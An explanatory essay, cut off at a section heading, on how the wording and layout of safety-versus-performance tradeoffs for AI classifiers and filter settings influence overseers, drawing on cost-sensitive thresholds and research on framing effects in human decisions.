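# How the presentation of safety and performance tradeoffs shapes the choices of human overseers

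## What an operating point is and how it reaches the people who choose it

Most AI systems can run at more than one level of caution. A company that offers a chatbot can set it to refuse many doubtful requests or only a few. A firm that uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer as well as answering questions, can let it delete files without asking or make it check first. A system's *operating point* is the setting it runs at, out of several that trade one good against another. An *overseer* is a person or body with the power to choose or change that setting, whether at the lab that built the system, at a regulator or at a customer.

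Overseers usually choose an operating point from a description that someone else wrote, such as a table of error rates or a settings page with a slider, and seldom watch the system at work first. Psychologists and economists have long studied how people's choices shift when the same options are worded or laid out differently. Their findings matter for AI because choosing an operating point partly means choosing whose interests to put at risk.

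A simple example is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, used to screen requests to an AI model. It gives each request a score that estimates the probability that the request is harmful. The company sets a *refusal threshold*, the score above which the system blocks a request or sends it to a weaker model. No classifier separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly. A *false positive* is a harmless request that the system flags or blocks, such as a biology student's question about how viruses enter cells, and a *false negative* is a harmful request that it lets through. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, draw this tradeoff as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with the share of harmful cases caught on one axis and the share of harmless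 cases wrongly flagged on the other. Each point on the curve corresponds to a threshold, from one that blocks nothing to one that blocks everything.

### The cost rule

If an overseer can put a price on each kind of mistake, the threshold follows by arithmetic. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, c_FP the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a false negative, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking is a mistake only if the request is harmless, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × c_FP. Letting the request through is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost is p × c_FN. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

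(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN.

Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP < p × (c_FP + c_FN), and dividing by the bracket gives the rule. Block when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the threshold from expected costs in this way, and adds that costs can be wasted time or the severity of an illness as well as money. The threshold depends only on the ratio between the costs of the two mistakes. If both are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, it is 1%, and at 999 times it is 0.1%.

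At a threshold of 1%, the system deliberately blocks many requests that are very probably harmless. The band of such requests is the *safety margin*. People whose requests fall in it may well think the classifier is broken, but it follows the same logic as the bank in Elkan's example, which declines a large credit card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. A *fallback* hands a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Someone who gets a weaker answer loses less than someone who gets none, so c_FP shrinks and the threshold can be lowered, provided that the weaker model is of little use to a person who means harm.

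The rule also works in reverse. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on medical tests, describes a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is in effect treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, since the odds at his threshold are 20 to 80. Every refusal threshold implies a ratio of this kind between the harms of its two possible errors, even if nobody has calculated it.

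According to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety classifiers in Southeast Asian languages, developers commonly use a cut-off of 0.5. If a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, that cut-off is right for someone who considers blocking a harmless homework question exactly as bad as missing an attack. Two of the classifiers tested, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, did best at a cut-off of around 0.1 on F1, a measure that rewards a classifier both for catching harmful cases and for being right when it flags one. Scores are not always accurate probabilities, which is another reason to test cut-offs on real cases. Elkan gives the same advice for one common family of classifiers whose estimates tend to be too extreme.

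Other developers fix one error rate and accept whatever the other turns out to be. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set the thresholds of their screening classifiers at Anthropic to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) describes practitioners who instead require the system to catch some minimum share of the true cases. A target of either kind is easier to state and check than a judgment about how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. But the target implies such a judgment, which an overseer also approves by approving the target.

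### One classifier at two settings

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, 1,000 of them harmful. The company can run its classifier at setting A or at setting B, which has a lower threshold.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests caught | 90% | 99% |
| Harmful requests missed | 100 | 10 |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | 0.5% | 4% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 4,995 | 39,960 |
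| Share of blocks that are mistaken | 85% | 98% |
| Share of all requests handled correctly | 99.5% | 96.0% |

Moving from A to B prevents 90 misses and adds 34,965 wrongful blocks, or about 388 wrongful blocks for each miss prevented. B is therefore better only if a miss is more than about 388 times as bad as a wrongful block. The cost rule gives the same result. B blocks everything that A blocks plus another 35,055 requests, 90 of them harmful, so each additional request has on average a 0.26% chance of being harmful. Under the rule, blocking these requests is worthwhile if the threshold is below 0.26%, which is the case once a miss is more than about 388 times as bad as a wrongful block.

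The figure depends on how rare harmful requests are. If there were 10,000 of them in the million, the same two settings would break even at 38.5 wrongful blocks per miss. Whether 388 wrongful blocks are too many to accept for preventing one miss is a judgement that depends on what gets through. Annoying 388 users is well worth it to stop one request that could help somebody make a biological weapon, but absurd to stop one request for an insulting joke.

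An engineer who has to explain the move from A to B to a superior can put it in several ways, all of them true:

- Misses fall by 90%.
- Wrongful blocks rise eightfold.
- Under B, 96% of harmless requests go through untouched.
- Under B, about 98% of blocks are mistaken.

Someone would probably favour B after hearing only that misses fall by 90%, but probably not after hearing only that 98% of blocks are mistaken. Neither figure is enough to work out the 388. The 90% doesn't show how many requests are at stake, which is 90 in a million. The 98% seems to count against B, but it is high mainly because harmful requests are rare, and even under A about 85% of blocks are mistaken.

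Overall accuracy is a worse guide than any of these. A handles 99.5% of requests correctly and B 96%, but a system that never blocked anything would score 99.9%, because 999 of every 1,000 requests are harmless. Provost and Fawcett use the same 999-to-1 ratio to show why accuracy is a poor measure when one class is rare. Accuracy also gives both kinds of error equal weight, and Provost and Fawcett doubt that the two are equally bad in any real domain.

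Wording can affect the costs themselves. Elkan examines a cost table that came with a dataset of German loan applicants. The specialists who drew it up mixed gains forgone with losses suffered. They set the cost of turning away a good customer at 1, the cost of lending to a bad one at 5, and the cost of a correct decision at 0. The 1 is a profit the bank failed to make and the 5 is money it lost, so the table measures them from different baselines. Elkan compares two groups of four customers between which the bank's assets differ by 8 units, but the table puts the difference at 6. Measuring every outcome from one fixed baseline corrects the error.

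### The frontier, and Google DeepMind's advice

One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) uses this definition to select training examples for AI agents. Neither A nor B dominates the other. The options that no other option dominates form the *Pareto frontier*, where improving on one goal means doing worse on another. A setting that caught 90% of harmful requests and blocked 1% of harmless ones would not be on the frontier, because A catches as many harmful requests and blocks fewer harmless ones.

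An option can be on the frontier and still never be the best choice. Take a setting that catches 92% of harmful requests and blocks 3% of harmless ones. Neither A nor B dominates it, but it is not the best of the three at any cost ratio, because whenever the ratio is high enough for it to beat A, B does better still. Provost and Fawcett show that a point can be the best choice under some combination of costs and base rates only if it lies on the curve's outer edge, its convex hull. Someone could still put the 92% setting on a menu, where it would look like a sensible compromise.

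*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of a frontier to the design of AI systems generally. It sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of tasks. Shah and colleagues expect that safer designs will often be worse in some other respect, and they call these cases safety-performance tradeoffs. They concede in a footnote that the name is loose, because safety is itself part of performance and nobody wants an unsafe agent. "Performance" stands for whatever else is at stake, such as cost, speed or reasoning ability.

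Shah and colleagues advise developers to expand the frontier, typically by making a safe design perform better. Occasionally a design improves both safety and performance. For example, models that write out their reasoning before they answer do better on hard tasks and are easier to oversee. Other designs involve a tradeoff. An agent that asks for approval before a consequential step gives its user a chance to catch mistakes, but users may prefer fewer interruptions as agents become more reliable. Shah and colleagues expect that agents that deliberately optimise less hard for their goal would lose too much performance for the method to be worth using.

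They also advise developers to measure the tradeoff in a setting as close to real deployment as possible. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), for example, compares methods for detecting prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. It tests the detectors at operating points that allow 1% or 5% false positives, and sets the thresholds twice, once on a curated set of prompts and once on prompts from real users, because a threshold that gives 1% false positives on curated prompts may not do so on real ones.

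Measurement is weakest where harm is rare, and this matters most for the decision to release a model. That decision has the same two errors, since a developer can hold back a safe model or release an unsafe one. Somebody who thought an unsafe release 50 times as bad as a needless delay should hold back any model with more than about a 2% chance of being unsafe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean test result should shift such an estimate. Suppose the question is whether a model gives harmful answers once in 1,000 prompts or half as often. A run of 520 prompts with no harmful answer multiplies the odds on the worse rate by 0.77, which is a small change. The same kind of test is much more useful for more common harms. When the question is whether the rate is 1% or half that, 458 clean prompts cut the odds on the worse rate tenfold.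 "No failures in 520 tests" can therefore be strong evidence or next to none, depending on the rates being compared.

Overseers would still have to choose an operating point even with perfect measurement and a better frontier. Shah and colleagues note that considerations of cost or complexity often force a developer to select a single design, but the screening example shows a deeper reason. Suppose that engineers build a new classifier that catches 99% of harmful requests and blocks only 0.5% of harmless ones. It dominates both A and B, so anyone would choose it over them. But the new classifier has a threshold too. If lowering it raised the catch rate to 99.9% and wrongful blocks to 4%, the classifier would miss nine fewer harmful requests and wrongly block 34,965 more harmless ones, or 3,885 for each additional harmful request caught. The overseer would face the same kind of choice as before,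 with ten times as many wrongful blocks for each additional catch.

Developers' efforts to improve the frontier do not always move it. In the experiments of *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), safer agents tended to be less helpful across all the training methods tested (R² = 0.77, meaning that a straight line accounted for about three quarters of the variation). Training for both at once only shifted the agents to another point on the same line. Better results were possible, because some models in the training data scored high on both, for instance by gathering information and then offering the user clear options without acting, but the trained agents did not learn to do this. *AEP* (2026), a proposal for how AI agents should work together, does not set one operating point for everybody, because different deployments may give different weight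 to privacy, speed and usefulness.

### Who chooses, and from what

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a powerful model needs before release. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions. Anthropic sometimes involves its board more directly. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's safety policy by the research organisation GovAI, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an independent body that elects some of the directors) must both approve the decision to go ahead if the case for it rests partly on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already there.

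Regulators also set thresholds. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, discuss the levels of computing power or numbers of users at which a rule starts to cover a developer, and ask policymakers to keep the ability to revise those thresholds. Deployers, the companies that build products on somebody else's model, come next, followed by the users of those products. People disagree about which of these parties should have *selection authority*, the recognised right to choose the operating point.

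At each step somebody lays out the options for the next person. *Choice architecture* is everything about that layout apart from the options themselves, and the settings pages that AI companies give to deployers are a good example. Google's *Safety settings*, written for developers who build on its Gemini models, offers four settings for each category of harm: Off, Block few, Block some and Block most. In code, "Block few" is called "block_only_high". The first name describes how much the filter will block, and the second describes how probable harm must be before it blocks anything. Google lists no error rates beside the four settings, so a developer cannot repeat the calculation that gave 388. The filters also act on the probability that content is unsafe, and Google warns that improbable harms can still be severe. In terms of the cost rule, every message in a category gets the same c_FN.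 Google's *Safety and content filters* explains that its cloud service has a method that takes severity into account, but only for customers who configure the filters in code. Customers who use the web console can filter only by probability.

A *default* is the option that takes effect if the chooser does nothing. Google turns the adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, citing the safety of the models themselves, but protections against core harms such as child endangerment always stay on. An older version of Google's page listed a different default, which blocked content with a medium or higher probability of being unsafe. Microsoft turns filters on by default in four categories, at medium severity. Customers can change the threshold freely but need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters partly or fully off. A developer who never changes the settings therefore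 gets a different operating point from each company.

A *framing effect* occurs when describing the same outcomes differently changes what people choose. For example, an overseer might choose B when told that misses fall by 90% but refuse it when told that wrongful blocks rise eightfold. *Choice overload* occurs when too many options lead people to choose worse, delay choosing or avoid it altogether. Google's page has only five categories with four positions each, but these allow 1,024 combinations.

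## How describing outcomes as gains or losses changes risky choices

The best-known experiment on framing is the disease problem from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). The participants were students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 of them to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. The students had to choose between two programmes, treating the stated consequences as exact scientific estimates. The first option read: "If Program A is adopted, 200 people will be saved." Program B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 people and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most of the students (72%) chose Program A.

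Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Their first option was "If Program C is adopted 400 people will die." Program D offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the sure option, and 78% chose the gamble.

A and C are the same programme, since saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die. B and D are also the same. Either the sure option or the gamble is a reasonable choice, but it's hard to justify choosing between them based on the wording. Each student saw only one version, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have switched if they had seen the other wording, because 72% took the sure option under one wording and 78% took the gamble under the other, and these shares must overlap by at least 50%. Tversky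 and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

### Prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with *prospect theory*, their theory of choice under risk. In the older theory of expected utility, a person multiplies the value of each final outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Both wordings describe the same final outcomes, so the wording should make no difference. In prospect theory, people instead value changes from a *reference point*, a neutral outcome that counts as zero. Readers who see "200 people will be saved" tend to start from 600 deaths and count each survivor as a gain, while those who see "400 people will die" tend to start from no deaths and count each death as a loss.

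The *value function* describes how much a gain or loss of a given size matters to someone. It flattens as gains or losses grow, so the difference between gaining $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between gaining $110 and $120, and the same is true of losses. It is also steeper for losses, so losing a sum feels worse than winning it feels good, which psychologists call *loss aversion*. *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Kühberger, 2023) gives the formula that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992. With their median estimates, a gain of x has the value x^0.88, and a loss of x has the value −2.25 × x^0.88.

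Applied to the disease problem, with probabilities taken at face value, the formula gives these results:

| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 200 saved for certain | 200^0.88 | 106 |
| One-third chance that 600 are saved | 1/3 × 600^0.88 | 93 |
| 400 die for certain | −2.25 × 400^0.88 | −439 |
| Two-thirds chance that 600 die | 2/3 × −2.25 × 600^0.88 | −418 |

The sure option has the higher value when the outcomes are gains, and the gamble does when they are losses. This reversal happens because the curve flattens as gains or losses grow. Saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, and 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400. Loss aversion, which people often cite, doesn't cause the reversal, because the factor of 2.25 multiplies both options in the loss version and so cannot change which is better. Prospect theory also replaces probabilities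 with *decision weights*, which are too low for moderate and high probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman think this pushes choices in the same direction.

A reference point can come from experience as well as from wording. Tversky and Kahneman describe a gambler who has lost $140 at the racetrack and is considering a $10 bet on a long shot. He is more likely to take the bet if he sees it as a chance to break even for the day than if he ignores his earlier losses and sees a chance to win $140 or lose $10. Kühberger describes an experiment in which Marsh and Kacelnik trained starlings to expect either one pellet of food or seven, then had them choose between a certain four pellets and an even gamble on two or six. Four pellets are a gain for a bird that expects one and a loss for a bird that expects seven, and the starlings showed a framing effect comparable to the one in humans.

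People who choose this way can end up with a plainly worse result. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. 73% of people took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which is better because it gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the two combined gambles to another 86 people, all of them chose the better one. An overseer who approves an AI system's settings one at a time could make the same kind of mistake.

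### Surgery or radiation

*On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (McNeil, Pauker and Sox, 1982) tested how framing affects a medical decision. The study asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some read the probability of living after each treatment, and others the probability of dying.

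In a version that Carleton College uses in teaching, 10 of 100 people who have surgery die during the operation or soon after it, 32 are dead within a year and 66 within five years. Of 100 people who have radiation, none die during treatment, 23 are dead within a year and 78 within five years. Surgery is therefore more dangerous at first but better in the long run. The same early risk can be described in terms of survival, with 90 people living through surgery and 100 through radiation, or in terms of mortality, with 10 people dying from surgery and none from radiation.

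McNeil and colleagues found that patients, students and physicians were all substantially more attracted to surgery when the figures described survival rather than death. According to *Puzzle*, a teaching page from Statistics.com, 84% of doctors in an experiment of this kind chose surgery after reading that 90% of patients survive the first month, compared with 50% after reading that 10% die.

In the disease problem, describing lives saved made the students cautious, but here describing survival made people more willing to accept an immediate risk of death. The effect of positive wording depends on which feature of which option it makes look better, so an overseer can't assume that it always favours the more cautious option.

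Factors other than wording also mattered. Surgery became more attractive when McNeil and colleagues named the treatments, and when they gave life expectancy instead of cumulative probabilities. The framing effect can also depend on who the patient is. In *Human decision-making in medicine*, a study of physicians' choices in hypothetical cases, physicians showed a typical framing effect when the patients had haemophilia but none when the patients were intravenous drug users.

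### Three types of framing and the size of their effects

Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) argue in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* that results on framing looked inconsistent because researchers were using one word for different things. *Risky-choice framing* changes the description of a set of options with different levels of risk, as in the disease problem. *Attribute framing* changes the description of a single property, as when a shop sells beef as 80% lean or 20% fat. *Goal framing* is used to persuade. For example, a leaflet can stress what people gain by having a cancer test or what they lose by not having one.

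Prospect theory cannot explain why people prefer beef labeled 80% lean to the same beef labeled 20% fat, because no gamble is involved. The usual explanation is that positive labels bring good things to mind. Describing an AI system by its accuracy or its error rate is also this kind of framing, called attribute framing, so evidence from the disease problem, which does involve a gamble, may not apply.

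Researchers usually report the size of these effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of framing in general combined more than 200 results from about 30,000 participants and found an average of 0.31. Steiger and Kühberger repeated the analysis in 2018 and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer significant results. Their corrected estimate was higher, at 0.52, although such corrections normally reduce the estimate.

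Large replications of the disease problem give slightly higher figures. The Many Labs project, in which many laboratories ran the same experiment and counted every result, found 0.60. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found 0.61 on a closely related measure. Kühberger estimates about 0.60 and equates this with a rise from 36% to 64% in the share of people who make a given choice.

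The difference is 28 percentage points, a little over half of the 50 points in the original experiment. In *Accelerating psychological science with metastudies*, DeKay, Rubinchik and colleagues varied features of the problem, including whether it concerned human lives, money, animals or crops, how much was at stake and how the probabilities appeared on the page. Kühberger reports that the average effect was about 26 points and held up across almost all of these variations.

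DeKay and colleagues also tested 13 probabilities. This matters for AI because the worst harms from AI are usually much less likely than the one-in-three chance used in most of these experiments. The 1992 version of prospect theory predicts that the pattern reverses at low probabilities, with people gambling on gains and playing safe on losses. Kühberger and colleagues looked for that reversal in a 1999 meta-analysis and did not find it.

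The evidence on attribute and goal framing is weaker. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Framming Effect* (Piñon and Gambara, 2005) combined 51 studies and found average effects of 0.44 for risky-choice framing, 0.26 for attribute framing and 0.44 for goal framing. Later meta-analyses of persuasive messages found a much smaller effect for goal framing, around 0.10, and Kühberger concludes that there is no consistent evidence for it. He thinks attribute framing is real but has found only one meta-analysis on it, which covers food. In that meta-analysis, positive labels had a large effect on people's attitudes (0.82) but almost none on their intentions (0.05). If the same is true beyond food, a flattering label could improve an overseer's opinion of a system without much affecting whether they approve it.

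Framing also affects moral judgments, though perhaps not by much. McDonald (2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found an effect of 0.50 when different people saw different wordings. Correcting for publication bias reduced the estimate to 0.22.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from hypothetical questions, and effects outside the laboratory can be much smaller. Some employers frame a bonus as money that workers already have and will lose if they miss a target. *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity* reports that these contracts raise output by 0.33 standard deviations in laboratory experiments but only 0.02 in field experiments. In *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world*, Siminoff and Fetting studied how 100 patients and their physicians made real decisions about further treatment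 for breast cancer. They expected patients to choose more aggressive treatment when physicians described the outcomes negatively, but found no significant association. A study of this size could miss a moderate effect. However, patients who discuss a real illness with a doctor may also hear the same outcome described in several ways, which laboratory participants usually don't.

### Officials and elected politicians

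Framing also affects experienced professionals, who may resemble overseers of AI systems more than students do. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) surveyed 2,878 professional staff at the World Bank and the Department for International Development (DfID), then the UK's aid ministry, around the time of the 2014 Ebola epidemic. Staff chose between two treatments for a disease that would infect 12,000 people. The first would save 4,000 of them for certain, which the other wording described as letting 8,000 die. The second was a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the 1,314 staff who read about lives saved, 22% chose the gamble, compared with 65% of the 1,277 who read about deaths.

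Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. They found that framing strongly affected the politicians' willingness to take risks, and that they were at least as prone as other people to common decision-making errors. Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren’t Better Decision Makers* reports an early version of the results, from 154 members of parliament who answered the disease problem.

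| Who chose | Share choosing the gamble, lives saved | Share choosing the gamble, deaths | Difference | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 28% | 78% | 50 points | Tversky and Kahneman |
| World Bank and DfID staff | 22% | 65% | 43 points | Banuri and colleagues |
| Canadian MPs | 34% | 79% | 45 points | Pacific Standard |
| Belgian MPs | 40% | 82% | 42 points | Pacific Standard |
| Israeli MPs | 53% | 68% | 15 points | Pacific Standard |
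| Participants in more than 40 similar studies | 37% | 59% | 22 points | Kühberger |

The smaller effect among Israeli politicians may be due to chance, since splitting 154 people among three countries and two wordings leaves only about 26 in each group. Pacific Standard reports that 515 Canadian citizens who answered the same question were, if anything, less susceptible to the wording than the politicians. In *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, Sheffer and Loewen gave a modified disease problem to 440 local politicians in the United States. The politicians' stated preferences also changed with the wording, and reminding them that they were accountable to voters made some of them more willing to take risks.

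Specialist knowledge didn't obviously help the aid staff either. The gap stayed at 43 to 45 points when Banuri and colleagues controlled for age, seniority, training and whether a person worked on health, so the mix of staff in the two groups doesn't explain it. The gap could still be smaller among the health specialists, who made up only about 4% of the sample.

Discussing the disease problem did not reduce the effect of its wording. At a retreat for DfID economists, Banuri and colleagues had 81 people answer the problem alone in the morning and again in pairs in the afternoon. The gap in choices between the two wordings was 17 points when people answered alone and slightly larger after they had talked. On another task, reading a table of data correctly, accuracy rose by 12% after discussion. Banuri and colleagues suggest that discussion helps when a problem has a right answer that people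 recognise once it is pointed out. The disease problem has no such answer, because both options are defensible.

### Whether the two wordings mean the same thing

The claim that these choices are irrational depends on the two versions being equivalent, but the psychologist David Mandel argues that readers may not see them that way. They may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, just as someone who says they have two coats to give away may have three. On that reading, at least 200 people survive under Program A, while at least 400 die under Program C. Program A is then better than Program C, and someone who picks A in one version and the gamble in the other is consistent.

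However, the disease problem includes an instruction to treat the estimates as exact, though readers may not take much notice of it. Experiments with money are better evidence, because readers have little room to interpret a fixed payment as "at least" that amount. Kühberger and colleagues ran a framing experiment with real payments in 2002 and found the usual effect when the sums were larger, but not when they were small.

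Kühberger makes the related objection that the disease problem states both possible outcomes of the gamble but only half of the outcome of the sure option. Readers learn that 200 people will be saved but must infer what happens to the other 400. The framing effect disappears when experimenters add to the sure option that 400 people will not be saved. It also disappears when they leave the sure option unchanged and delete the statement that the gamble may save nobody.

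Prospect theory does not easily explain the effect of that deletion. Saving nobody has a value of zero in the gain version, so leaving it out should not change the calculation. *Fuzzy-trace theory*, a rival theory from the psychologists Reyna and Brainerd, explains the effect better. They propose that people reduce the options to their simplest meaning. The sure option becomes "some people will be saved" and the gamble becomes "some people will be saved or nobody will", which makes the sure option look better. Removing the words about saving nobody removes this contrast. However, no single theory accounts for everything. When Huizenga and colleagues tested four models against each other in 2023, a mixture of them best fitted most people's choices.

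Sher and McKenzie give a different reason why readers may be sensible to respond to framing, which is that a speaker's choice of words is evidence of what the speaker knows. They call this *information leakage*. People tend to describe something by a property that is higher than they expected, so somebody who calls a glass half full has probably watched it being filled. Similarly, a report that 200 people will be saved suggests that the writer expected fewer survivors and thinks well of the programme.

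In a laboratory the hint is uninformative, because the experimenter assigns the wordings at random, but the participants cannot know that. At work the hint is often accurate. An engineer who tells a superior that a lower refusal threshold cuts misses by 90% probably favours lowering it. If the engineer is well informed and wants what the superior wants, following the hint is a sensible shortcut. If the engineer has other reasons for wanting the change, a superior who follows the hint adopts a recommendation that nobody has argued for. So even if Sher and McKenzie are right and the overseer is perfectly rational, the person who writes the description still influences the choice.

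Their account also suggests a remedy, which is to fix the reporting template in advance. They consider two descriptions fully equivalent only if the speaker's preferences had no part in the choice between them, for example if a coin toss decided it. A fixed template would have much the same effect, since an engineer who must always give the same figures in the same order cannot signal anything by selecting them.

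### Relative and absolute risk

An *absolute* risk reduction is the old risk minus the new one, and a *relative* reduction is that difference as a fraction of the old risk. A safeguard that lowers the risk of an accident from 20% to 10% halves it, and so does one that lowers it from 2 in a million to 1 in a million. The absolute reduction is 10 percentage points in the first case and 1 in a million in the second. "Halves the risk" leaves out the starting risk, as "misses fall by 90%" did in the screening example.

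Even when people know the starting level of a risk, equal reductions do not seem equally valuable to them. Under prospect theory, people give too much weight to small probabilities, so cutting a risk from 1% to zero should appeal to them more than cutting it from 2% to 1%. Tversky and Kahneman describe an unpublished study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein of a hypothetical vaccine that lowers the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the same protection less attractive when told that the vaccine worked in half of all cases than when told that it gave complete protection against one of two equally likely virus strains with identical symptoms.

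Tversky and Kahneman call this the *pseudocertainty effect*, because the outcome is certain only under a condition that people tend to ignore. In another of their examples, lives were at risk only if a disease was caused by a particular virus, which had a probability of 10%. If it was, one programme would lose 75 lives for certain and the other had an 80% chance of losing 100. Overall, the choice was between a 10% chance of losing 75 lives and an 8% chance of losing 100. Most people preferred the first option when they saw the problem in that form, but when they read about the virus, they answered as though it were certain to be present and preferred the 80% chance of losing 100 lives to the sure loss of 75.

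The same thing could happen with AI safeguards. "Stops every attack of this type" sounds better than "stops half of all attacks", even if attacks of that type are half of all attacks. An overseer can check for this by asking how many attacks of all types would get through, out of how many attempts.

### Showing both frames

The most direct remedy for a one-sided description is to give both sides. In 2001, Druckman described the sure option in the disease problem as saving 200 people and letting 400 die, and the framing effect disappeared. Kühberger notes that the experiment does not show why this worked. Readers saw both words, "saved" and "die", and also both numbers, 200 and 400. If seeing both numbers removed the effect, a report could use only one kind of wording, as long as it gave the outcome for everyone.

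A report can show an overseer both the gains and the losses. For a classifier, it can list the harmful requests caught and missed, and the harmless requests let through and blocked, all as counts out of the same total. These counts also show the starting level, which a relative figure leaves out. The overseer must still make the decision, just as someone who knows that a programme saves 200 people and lets 400 die must still decide whether to gamble on saving all 600.

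In a review of research on framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) stress that its effects are not inevitable, because people can always reframe an issue for themselves or for others. The aid economists who discussed the disease problem in pairs could have done this, but both members of each pair had read the same version. Neither would have seen the other wording unless one of them thought to restate the figures. Pairing someone who had read about lives saved with someone who had read about deaths would have been a fairer test of whether discussion weakens framing effects.

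## Choosing between AI systems described by accuracy or by error rate

A system that is right in 95% of cases is wrong in 5%, and a supplier can put either figure in the manual. Experiments have tested whether the choice of figure affects which system people choose, how much they trust it, or whether they follow its advice. An effect on one of these outcomes doesn't imply an effect on the others.

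### Which system people choose

Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, asked 468 people to imagine that they were deployers choosing one of three AI systems. The more accurate a system was, the less it revealed about how it reached its decisions. The participants were recruited through an online platform, and most lived in the UK.

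| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy wording | 75% correct | 85% correct | 95% correct |
| Error wording | 25% wrong | 15% wrong | 5% wrong |
| Transparency | Full | Partial | None |

Some participants read the three systems' accuracy rates and others read their error rates. Each participant chose a system for one of four uses: diagnosing an eye disease from images of the retina, screening job applicants, predicting whether borrowers would repay a loan, or selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme. Hunsicker and colleagues told all participants that the three systems were already in use for similar purposes, so that none would seem unfit.

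The researchers expected the error wording to make people more likely to choose System C. Reading about errors should make people think of losses, and people who dislike losses should give up some transparency to avoid them. The error wording should also make System C's advantage look larger, since moving from A to C cuts errors by four fifths but raises the number of correct predictions by only about a quarter.

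Hunsicker and colleagues found that the wording made no significant difference. The odds of a choice are the probability that someone makes it divided by the probability that they don't. Among people who read accuracy rates, the odds of preferring a more accurate system were 0.81 times the odds among people who read error rates. This *odds ratio* is in the predicted direction, but its 95% confidence interval (0.58 to 1.14) includes 1, which would mean no effect.

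The model that Hunsicker and colleagues fitted to the choices implies that about 41% of people choosing for medicine would take System C after reading error rates, if they did not have to justify their choice. An odds ratio of 0.81 lowers this to 36% for people who read accuracy rates, and the ends of its interval correspond to 29% and 44%.

The field of use mattered more. Compared with medicine, the odds of preferring accuracy were 0.53 times as high in hiring and in credit scoring, and 0.60 times as high in criminal justice. In the same model, the share choosing System C falls from 41% in medicine to 27% in hiring. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people see medical errors as more serious and don't expect to follow a doctor's reasoning anyway. Even so, field, wording and accountability together explained only about 4% of the variation in choices. People who were generally inclined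 to trust automated systems tended to prefer accuracy, and people who enjoy exploring technology tended to prefer transparency. But Hunsicker and colleagues measured these traits after the choice, so the choice may have influenced the answers.

### What the null result can show

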